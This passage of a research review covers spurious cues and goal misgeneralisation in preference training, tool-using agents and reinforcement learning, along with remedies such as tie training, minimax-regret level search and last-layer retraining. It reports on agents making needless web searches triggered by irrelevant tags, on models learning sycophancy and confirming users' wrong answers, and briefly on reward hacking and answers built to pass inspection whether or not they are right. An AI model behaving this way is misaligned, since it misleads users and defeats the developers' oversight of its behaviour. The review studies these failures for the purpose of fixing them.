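A neural network's features do not come labelled, so the next experiment hid them. It used artificial answers, each with a hidden quality, some features that reflected the quality and some cues that correlated with it. A fixed random network scrambled the features and cues together, and a second network learned from pairs of the scrambled results. In the test, the cues correlated with low quality instead of high. The trained network chose correctly only about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and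 stayed near 25% as the number of training pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. Judging by the published settings, the intended features carried noise about as large as the variation in quality, while the strongest cue was almost noise-free. That cue was therefore the better guide in training, much as the background was for the classifier of cows and camels in fog.

The third experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about a billion parameters, to recommend one of two hotels from their descriptions. A hotel's value depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other features, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect value but tracked it almost perfectly in training, with a correlation strength of 0.99. After DPO training on 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same correlation. Its accuracy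 fell to 74% when the seven features were uncorrelated with value and to 64% when the correlation was reversed.

A score of 64% is still better than guessing, so the model had also learned something about price and distance. Its training text spelled out every feature, and seven details all pointed the same way. Natural answers rarely contain such regular cues. The experiment shows that DPO can make a language model rely heavily on cues, but it does not estimate how much reliance ordinary preference data produce.

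### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose a remedy, which they call tie training, that changes the data but not the loss function. They add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in their cues, and randomly label one answer in each pair the winner.

Randomly labelled pairs of equally good answers shrink the weight on a spurious cue, because the loss produces a larger update when the model is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right. For example, if the model prefers the longer of two equally good answers by a margin of 2, it gives that answer a probability of 88%. A label that favours the longer answer then pushes the weight on length up with a strength of 0.12, while a label that favours the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. The average is a downward push of 0.38, which fades as the margin shrinks and stops when the model is indifferent.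 The intended features are the same in both answers, so these pairs do not change their weights.

In a simplified version of the linear model, the cue's weight falls to at most this fraction of its former size:

$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\alpha\lambda + (1-\alpha)\tau}$$

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is how much the cue varies within ordinary pairs and τ is how much it varies within ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties, the weight falls to about 32% when the cue varies five times as much in ties as in ordinary pairs, and to 70% when it varies equally in both. The result also requires that ties do not weaken one route to the cue while strengthening the other.

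In the experiment with scrambled features, a training set with 25% ties raised accuracy under reversed cues from about 25% to about 70%, although the ties made little difference when there were few training pairs. In the hotel experiment, 30% of the training pairs were ties. In one version, one hotel in each tie had the best of every irrelevant detail and the other had the worst. In another, the details followed value as usual, so hotels of nearly equal value also looked alike.

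| Training data | Details follow value | Details unrelated to value | Details reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ greatly in the details | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With ties that differ little | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The last two rows contain equal amounts of extra data, so the ten-point difference between them under reversal comes from the kind of tie. A model that ignored the seven details would score about the same in every column. The best tie-trained model still lost about ten points when the details became unrelated to value, so it was still using them. In a separate series of runs, 10% ties raised accuracy under reversal from 64% to about 75%, and 50% ties raised it to 86%.

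The main advantage of tie training over methods that correct for one named cue, such as length penalties, is that developers don't need to know what the cues are. If annotators judge two answers to be equally good and the answers happen to differ in length, tone and layout, the tie reduces the weight on all three. But somebody has to judge that the answers are equally good, which is hard for the most important cue, how good an answer looks. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that nobody can observe quality directly, and that the best available measure may be how good an answer looks after careful inspection. Answers tied on that measure can still differ in how good they look at a glance, so tie training would reduce the weight on a superficially good appearance. The reply conceded that tie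 training cannot correct flaws that careful inspection misses. It would not, for example, correct a model that has learned to produce answers that survive careful inspection whether or not they are right.

### Which ties to use

Moya returned to the method with a partly different group in *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026). They start from the fact that a tie changes nothing if the model is already indifferent between the two answers, and derive how much each tie would reduce reliance on the cues. The reduction depends on the size of the model's margin on that tie and on whether training on it pushes against the model's actual reliance. In linear models, the derived value correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of individual ties.

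Calculating this for a language model takes a lot of compute, and the exact calculation requires a list of the cues. The researchers show that, if the ties vary in the same way as the ordinary pairs, a rule that needs much less compute and no gradients does best on average among rules that use only margins. Under this rule, the developer trains the model on ordinary pairs, measures its margin on every candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest margins in either direction.

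They tested it on a version of the hotel task and on a task built from real pairs of safe and unsafe answers. In the second task the safe answer was always the preferred one, and the researchers added emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, the margin rule gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed hotels, against 74.6% for 500 random ties. On the emoji task it gave 68.4%, against 59.3%. The rule needed 300 ties on the hotel task and 500 on the emoji task to beat 750 random ties.

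The ties in these experiments were reliable because the researchers made each one by taking a winning answer and altering only its cues. If people or models had judged the ties, choosing them by margin could favour mistaken ones. Among pairs that an annotator wrongly called equal, the model's margin will often be largest where one answer really is better and the model detects the difference. Training on these pairs would teach the model to ignore a real difference. Moya and Matlia's group leave open how to construct reliable ties and how many to use.

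Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found that some preference data contain pairs that amount to ties. They wanted to help a model recall facts it had recently learned from a set of documents. A common method treats the reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. But about two thirds of the model's answers agreed with the reference answer on the facts and differed only in style, such as length and wording. Ordinary DPO on these pairs lowers the probability of correct answers because of their phrasing, and it did not improve accuracy.

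Yamamoto and Kawahara had a second language model check each pair for factual agreement. They kept the labels of pairs with a real factual difference. In pairs that differed only in style, they swapped winner and loser, and they weighted these pairs so that the total push towards the reference style was zero. For example, if two pairs in five have a factual difference, each of the other three gets a weight of 2/3, and the total push is 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. This method improved accuracy where ordinary DPO had not. On a test of facts that change over time, the model answered 98.2% of questions correctly, including questions about what used to be true.

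The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and it depends on the style difference being about the same in every pair. That is plausible here because one model wrote all the losing answers and all the winners followed one template. Mistakes by the model that checks the facts also affect the method, just as mistakes in judging two answers equal affect tie training. The results are still useful evidence that such pairs occur without anyone constructing them, and that ordinary preference training on them can do damage on a task with real documents.

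### Web searches that no question needed

Language models that act as agents decide how to reach an answer, for example whether to search the web, and developers often train these decisions by rewarding only the final answer. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues, whose measure of cue reliance was described earlier, tested whether such agents learn to use tools in response to irrelevant cues.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 questions, half of them factual questions, where a web search helps, and half maths problems, where a Python interpreter helps. The model could use either tool on any question and earned a reward of 1 for a right answer. In each training run, the researchers added one of three irrelevant tags to the factual questions only: text resembling an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between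 markers. They then tested the model on new maths problems, each with and without the tag, from the collection used in training (DeepMath) and from one it had not trained on (GSM8K).

| Tag | Maths problems | Searched, with tag | Searched, without | Correct, with tag | Correct, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
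| Reference | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Reference | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer format | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |
| Answer format | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The tags raised the rate of searching by up to 39.2 percentage points in agents that had trained with them, but by at most 1.8 points in agents that had trained on the same questions without them. The first group had therefore learned the association in training.

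A developer who scored only the final answers would have missed much of this. The web-index tag made the agent search about eight times as often on DeepMath problems, while its accuracy fell by 0.6 points. A needless search wastes time and money even when the answer is right, and a needless call to a tool that sends messages or deletes files could itself do harm. Scoring final answers would have revealed a problem with the answer-format tag, however, because accuracy on GSM8K was almost 12 points lower with the tag than without it. The agent searched in fewer than one in ten of those problems, so some other effect of the instruction must have contributed.

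The reward in this experiment scored answers correctly but did not score searches. Two policies, "search if the question needs it" and "search if the tag is there", earned nearly the same reward in training, because the tag appeared only on questions where a search helped. Calling the second policy a goal would add little, because the agent still seems to be trying to answer the question and to use the tag only to decide whether to search.

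### A tool the agent had not learned to use

In the reverse experiment, the researchers attached programming-related tags, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the maths problems. They tested whether the agent would then run needless Python code on factual questions, and found that it did not. The tags changed the rate of Python calls on those questions by between −0.3 and +5.2 points, and the largest change was close to the 4.1-point change for an agent trained without the tag.

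Yang and colleagues explain the asymmetry by saying that the agent had learned to search well but had not learned to use Python to improve its answers. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. A plausible mechanism is that each correct answer reinforces whatever the agent did to reach it, including any habit of searching when the tag is there. If Python rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one, there is little to reinforce.

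Another possible explanation is that the meaning of the search tags suited their tool better, so the researchers swapped the tags. Programming tags on factual questions raised the rate of needless searches on maths by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. Search tags on maths problems produced no meaningful rise in needless Python calls. In these runs, a strong association formed only when the agent had learned the tool and the tag suited it.

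These results do not establish the study's broader suggestion that agents become more susceptible to such cues as they become more capable. They compare one tool that the agent learned to use with one that it did not, in a single model with one training run per condition. Training the same agent on maths for longer, until it learned to use Python, would test the explanation directly. The results with swapped tags also suggest that associations from a model's earlier training matter a good deal, and these could favour or disfavour a cue regardless of the agent's skill.

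The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. Yang and colleagues varied the share of questions with the answer-format tag that were factual. When all of them were factual, the tag raised searching on DeepMath problems by 21.7 points. The increase was about 12 points at 90% and 80%, and there was no increase at 70%. This looks like a threshold, which would be good news if it held generally, because many natural cues are weaker than the threshold. But each setting was run only once, so the threshold's position is uncertain, and the earlier maze results suggest that it may vary between random seeds.

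### A penalty for needless calls

To remove the habit, the researchers gave the agent feedback on each tool call as well as on the answer. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether a competent model could have answered the question without the tool. Each call judged needless reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, so two such calls cancelled out a correct answer. Needless searches on maths problems fell to 0.3% or less with every tag. Accuracy on the tagged maths problems also rose in every case, for example from 83.0% to 92.8% on GSM8K with the web-index tag.

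The penalty works because, on tagged questions, an agent that always searches now earns less reward than one that searches only when the question needs it. But the results reported for the penalised agents are for maths problems, where the right number of searches is close to zero. An agent that had become reluctant to search at all would do equally well on them, so they don't establish that the agents still searched when a factual question required it. As with any system that learns from a classifier, the agent could also learn to follow the cues the judge relies on.

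### How far this carries to deployed models

All of these experiments on cues used small models and cues that the researchers chose. The language models had one and seven billion parameters, and the cues in the hotel and tool experiments were much more regular than the wording of natural answers. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), which compared DPO with two other fine-tuning methods at cue correlations of 10% and 90%, also relied on synthetic tasks. These designs make the results interpretable, because only an experimenter who sets the correlation can reverse it. But they make it hard to say how strong the effect is in a commercial model, which learns from many kinds of data at once.

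Most evidence from models trained on real human feedback describes their behaviour without establishing its cause. Moya and colleagues cite studies that found that such models favour long answers regardless of quality, agree with users' mistaken beliefs and overuse lists and other formatting. The theory predicts these behaviours, and they have persisted across models from several developers, so some common feature of preference data is probably responsible. But the models would also behave this way if raters simply like long, agreeable and tidy answers. In that case the training signal is wrong, and improving generalisation would not help.

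Unlike most other remedies, tie training acts on the weight a model gives a cue, whatever the reason for that weight. It should therefore reduce length bias even when raters share the bias, provided that the people who pick the ties judge quality more carefully than those who labelled the ordinary pairs. A developer could test this on a production model with ordinary preference data by training two copies, one with ties and one with the same number of extra ordinary pairs, and comparing how each scores answers whose content stays fixed while their length, tone or claims of success change.

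## Training methods that separate the cue from the goal

When a cue always accompanies the intended feature in training, the data don't show which of the two the designers meant. A training method can separate them only with extra information. Tie training gets this information from pairs of equally good answers, and the penalty for needless tool calls gets it from a judge. Other methods need situations where only the cue or only the intended feature is present, labels that mark the cue, or a person who can answer a question. Each method tends to fail when developers can't supply the information it needs.

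### Levels that tell two goals apart

In reinforcement learning, developers can often create distinguishing cases by changing the environment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines these cases exactly. A level is one instance of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, mouse and cheese in place. Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in that corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a fixed amount *C*.

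Moving the cheese out of the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy then gets no reward, so training on that level doesn't favour one policy over another.

Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so assume that it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. The study's first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and there

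$$\text{best possible return} - \text{its return} > \beta C$$

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best. A policy that always goes to the corner loses nothing in the other 99% of levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most 0.01 below the best and training can stop with this policy. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average return there is more than 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 below the best.

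The theorem shows only that training could end with this policy. Whether it does depends on the learner's inductive bias, which the theorem does not cover. The same arithmetic shows when training rules the policy out. If the policy also loses more than 0.8 in every distinguishing training level, its average loss exceeds the tolerance of 0.02 once 2.5% of the training levels are distinguishing.

### Training against the worst mix of levels

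Developers could raise that share by hand if they knew which levels were distinguishing, but usually they don't. The study's proposal is to let a program search for them, using regret as its guide. A policy's regret in a level θ is the gap between the best possible return there and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on whichever mix Λ makes that regret largest:

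$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The program that chooses the mix is called the adversary. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary can produce high regret by choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and it will keep doing so until the mouse goes to the cheese.

According to the second theorem, a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is within ε of the best possible return on any mix of levels from the same space. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mix, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole level can act optimally in each one. With ε = 0.02, the shortfall in the example is at most 0.02 instead of more than 0.76, however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix. If the policy sees only part of the level, the bound grows by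 the regret that no policy could avoid. It also grows in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mix.

An adversary that looks for high regret discards mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, because every policy scores zero there and so has zero regret. When the researchers used an adversary that looked for low return instead, it chose these mazes. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ones, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

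The theorem holds even if nobody knows the proxy goal or can recognise a distinguishing level. It assumes that developers can train in such levels once the adversary finds them, which is realistic in a simulator, and that the reward is correct there, which is more doubtful. Designers write rewards with ordinary situations in mind and may well have made mistakes about unusual ones, as the researchers acknowledge. The search could make such mistakes worse, because a level where the reward wrongly penalises sensible behaviour looks like a level with high regret.

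### The search in three grid games

The researchers tested the idea in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tested shares of zero and 100%. The last column of the table below gives roughly the share that ordinary training needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Game | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
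|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

The 2% of levels with a moved coin that sufficed in CoinRun is therefore not a general figure.

Two kinds of adversary were compared with ordinary training. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, so that one rare and useful level can become many similar ones.

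Both adversaries need an estimate of the best possible return in each level, and a practical one is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the exact value, which for keys and chests meant comparing 21,600 orders of collection in every level. Exact solvers are rarely available outside such games.

ACCEL with the exact value avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the cue from the goal. In the corner game, when 1% of levels did so, every regret-based method succeeded and ordinary training failed. Computing time roughly doubled, from 40 to 80 minutes per run in the two cheese games.

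With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The agent rarely gets a high return by luck on levels with ten keys and three chests, so its best result there was far below what was possible. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and the adversary skipped levels it should have chosen. Even with successful methods, the mouse still did not reach the cheese in some positions.

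Longer ordinary training helped a little. The first theorem suggests it would, because more training should bring the policy closer to the best return. When one level in 1,000 distinguished the cue from the goal, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. When such levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match most of the regret-based methods at 200 million.

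The number of times the input repeated the cue also mattered. In the main dish experiment, the agent's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare, but extra copies of the dish's position made it much less robust. This agrees with the work on classifiers, in which networks relied more on cues that were easy to extract. The regret-based methods did about equally well however many copies there were, presumably because the adversary can identify high-regret levels regardless of which cues are easy for the agent to detect.

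### Labels for the cue

Someone who trains a classifier on a fixed collection of photographs often can't generate new cases, but the collection may contain a few exceptions to the correlation. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues studied in 2019, makes more use of those exceptions. It requires a label for the cue on every training example, so that the program can form the groups *g*, of size *n*<sub>g</sub>, that worst-group accuracy uses. It then minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

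$$\min_{f}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Training on average error gives the last group little influence because it makes up only 1.2% of the examples, whereas worst-group training uses that group's loss whenever that loss is the highest. The practical algorithm uses a softer version of this rule.

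The new objective did not work well on its own because these networks fit even the exceptions in training, which left it nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights (10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds) or by ending training early. The table gives the accuracy on new examples from the worst group.

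| Data | Restraint on fitting | Average-error training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Celebrity photographs | Usual | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Celebrity photographs | Strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Celebrity photographs | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
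| Sentence pairs | Usual | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Sentence pairs | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Without worst-group training, the strong penalty lowered accuracy on the rare groups in the two image tasks. A network that can't fit all its training examples has to make some errors, and average-error training puts them in the rare groups because errors there add least to the average. Worst-group training shifts them to other groups. On Waterbirds, combining it with the strong penalty gave an average accuracy of 96.6%, slightly below the ordinary network's 97.3%. The strong penalty didn't help on the sentence-pair task.

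Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the penalised Waterbirds network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding an allowance proportional to 1/√*n*<sub>g</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>g</sub> is the group's size. The allowance is about eight times as large for a group of 56 examples as for one of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group.

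The method remained a strong benchmark for several years. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, still described it as the state of the art on several data sets, but also cited evidence that simpler methods, such as discarding examples from the large groups, come close when carefully tuned. Other researchers have tried to avoid the need for cue labels by training one network normally, treating the examples it classifies poorly as likely exceptions, and giving those examples more weight when training a second network. But as Kirichenko and colleagues point out, researchers tuned all these methods on a validation set in which the rare groups were well represented. The methods therefore still depended on information about the cue, in the validation data rather than the training data.

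None of this works if a group is empty. When every waterbird appears on water, weighting can't create a waterbird on land.

### A small balanced set

Last-layer retraining needs much less labelled data. A developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one on a small set of new examples with equal numbers from each group. The last layer only weighs the features that the earlier layers extract, so retraining it amounts to fitting a linear classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues reported that this matched or outperformed the best existing methods, and that it took only minutes on one graphics processor for large image networks.

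To find out why it works, they trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group.

| Training pictures | Tested on ordinary backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird half the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
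| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognised birds about as well as the other networks when the background was removed. It had learned about the birds but gave the background too much weight. This agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's later finding that the last layer accounts for most of the forgetting.

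These networks had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so a further experiment used networks that started from random weights. The top half of each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the cue. The bottom half showed something harder to classify (a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck) and always determined the label. When the cue agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, retraining the last layer recovered nearly all the accuracy possible from the bottom half. When the cue always agreed, the original network scored 0% on pictures where the two disagreed. Retraining still recovered high accuracy for the digits and clothes, but not for the cars and trucks, where the intended feature was much more complicated than the cue.

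A network can still learn the intended feature when the spurious correlation is perfect, but the correlation can prevent this if the feature is hard enough to learn. The balanced set must also consist of examples the network was not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the training data gave clearly worse results, probably because the network already fits those examples, including the exceptions to the correlation.

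*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) challenges the claim that retraining a classifier's last layer is enough to make it robust to spurious correlations. It tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. This is plausible because retraining only the last layer can change the weight on each feature but can't split a feature that mixes the cue with the intended one.

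### Several environments

Sometimes nobody has labelled the cue, but the data come from several sources in which its link with the label varies. Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses that variation. Developers record only which environment *e* each example came from. Training looks for a representation Φ of the input and a classifier *w* on top of it that have a low total error, subject to a condition:

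$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{where } w \text{ is the best classifier on } \Phi \text{ in every environment } e$$

In the coloured digits, for example, the best log-odds weight on the digit is about 1.1 in both batches of training pictures, because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in each. The best weight on the colour is about 1.4 in the batch where the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and 2.2 in the batch where it agrees 90% of the time. No single weight on the colour is best in both batches, so a representation that includes the colour breaks the condition, while one that keeps only the digit satisfies it.

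The condition excludes only cues whose strength varies between the environments that the developers have. If 90% of the coloured pictures had matched in both batches, the condition would not have excluded colour. It would also fail to exclude chest tubes on X-rays of collapsed lungs if doctors use them equally often at every hospital.

Such methods have a poor record in practice. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that methods designed to generalise to new conditions hardly beat ordinary training on image data. This may be because natural data sets seldom vary in the one respect that matters, or because their environments differ in so many ways at once that the stable feature is hard to pick out.

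### Several reward hypotheses

A learner can also keep more than one hypothesis about its reward and try to find out which is right. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Their algorithm, ACE, first trained in the usual levels, with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved the first 50 steps of each. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it formed two hypotheses about what had been rewarded, one that gave a high value to reaching the right-hand end and another that gave a high value to getting the coin. The training levels could not distinguish these hypotheses because the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the new levels could.

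A person looked at two images, each of which scored highly under a different one of the two reward hypotheses, and chose the one with the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. A more cautious version received no human answer and used the average of the two hypotheses as its reward. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place.

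| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent scored less than four points higher than the agent that moved right at random, a margin the researchers attribute to the ordinary agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The agent using the chosen hypothesis scored a further 12.6 points higher. When the coin was behind the agent at the end of a level, the ACE agent went back for it.

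The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", is too strong. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a score for an agent trained with randomly placed coins, it is hard to tell how many of those misses come from a lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it forms its hypotheses. The result has also been shown in only one game.

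The approach is still instructive because it needs little human input. One yes-or-no answer is enough to choose between two hypotheses, and three would be enough for eight. But the list must include the right hypothesis, and the learner must see situations in which the hypotheses disagree, even if it receives no reward there. A list containing only the end of the level and the coin would not distinguish running to the end from seeking tall walls or simply pressing right. Here the choice was the coin, so that distinction was not needed.

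### Asking a language model or an expert

Developers may not know which cue to worry about, and a language model can make suggestions. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for trained classifiers. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried it while an agent was still learning. They used the maze game with the cheese confined to a region in the upper right corner, which they varied in size. Their method had four steps:

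1. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and recorded 300 of the agent's attempts.
2. They gave these attempts to GPT-4 Turbo, described the setup and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location.
3. Following its suggestion, they generated mazes with the cheese anywhere, recorded 158 attempts there, and had GPT-4 choose the better attempt in about 1,800 pairs. It favoured whichever came second (56% against 43%), so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.
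4. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the game's own reward for the last third of training, which took place in the original mazes.

The method improved performance on random mazes for seven region sizes and made no difference for three. It helped most at size 4 and did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner itself.

The failure at size 1 comes from the last step. The new reward model may well have correctly scored trips to the wrong place, but in the original mazes the corner was never the wrong place, so the agent never received that correction. With a larger region, the agent sometimes received it. A better reward helps only in situations where it favours different behaviour from what the agent already does. A more capable model than GPT-4 Turbo would probably identify the confusion more reliably and choose between attempts more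 accurately, but it would not remove this limit.

Training the agent directly in the new mazes would have been simpler, but Nait El Barj and Sautory assume developers can't do this, either because they can't change the training environment or because they have no reward for the new one. The first assumption seems inconsistent with step 3, which required running the agent in new mazes. The second is more realistic, since a developer may be able to simulate a situation without knowing how to score it.

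An agent could instead ask for help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert for the right action, at a penalty. This could help even if the developers have no cases before deployment that separate the cue from the goal. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 for following the proxy goal in the wrong situation and 0.05 for asking. Asking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of being in such a situation is above 0.05/0.8, or about 6%.

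That chance is hard to estimate. A maze with the cheese in the middle contains the same walls, mouse and cheese as any other, so it may not look unfamiliar. The agent's confidence is a poor guide if the cue is strong, as Wang and colleagues found with language models that gave confident answers about people who did not exist. An agent that is sure the reward is in the corner has no reason to ask for help.

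### Agreement with oneself

Consistency training teaches a language model to give similar answers across repeated attempts or differently worded prompts. It uses the model's own outputs as the target, so it appears to need nothing from outside the model. It is inexpensive and needs few or no labels, and developers have used related methods, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, in several well-known models. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a known fault, then measured whether consistency training reduced or worsened the fault.

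One fault was sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which arose in a way that closely resembles goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained models on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. Both "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" fitted this data equally well, and the trained models went on to confirm wrong answers.

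Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse, and only 25% of 174 runs reduced it. One method trains the model on drafts it has reviewed and improved itself, which raised its rate of agreement with wrong answers by 7.8 percentage points on average. Another trains the model to match its internal activity on a prompt containing the user's opinion to its activity on the same question without it. That raised the rate by 18.8 points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs.

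These methods reinforce what a model already does, whether good or bad. Earlier researchers had used the activity-matching method to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting models. The earlier models usually answered well when the prompt contained no opinion, but Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the training targets were often sycophantic too. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the basic versions of Llama 3.1, but had almost no average effect on the versions that had already been through preference training.

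The evidence that consistency training entrenches shortcuts covers only one learned shortcut, agreement with the user, and comes mainly from models without earlier preference training. The study also planted a more typical spurious correlation, in which restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" were always positive in training. Half of the 173 runs weakened the models' reliance on the word. The two methods with the largest effects moved it in opposite directions, and neither result was statistically significant.

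Consistency training also reduced two other faults more often than not: reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and emergent misalignment. Africa and Mani suggest that it suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens coherent behaviour. They found that models of different sizes gave much more varied answers when hacking rewards than when flattering users. But relying on the word "ambiance" seems as simple and steady a rule as agreeing with the user, and consistency training had no systematic effect on it. Something else must also be involved, perhaps how the methods select or revise answers. Training on the model's own single answers, without selecting or revising them, did not increase sycophancy.

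A model that always agrees with the user and one that always checks the arithmetic are both perfectly consistent, so agreement between a model's own answers can't show which behaviour its developers wanted.

### Cases that nobody can reach

The grid-game experiments also included training on an original mix with no distinguishing levels. Prioritised replay failed in this setting because it can only repeat levels that the generator has produced. ACCEL also failed when its edits moved walls but never changed the relation between the cheese and the corner. It avoided goal misgeneralisation when its edits could put the cheese anywhere. But a person had written the edit that moves the cheese, so the method could already produce distinguishing levels.

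Developers don't always need to train on the exact cases that matter. In a further experiment, the training levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner placed the cheese only within a limited region near the corner, while the test levels placed it anywhere. Regret-based training sometimes produced a mouse that went to the cheese wherever it was, but ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. A few nearby cases can be enough to make the intended goal the easier one to learn, though how far the learned behaviour generalises again depends on inductive bias.

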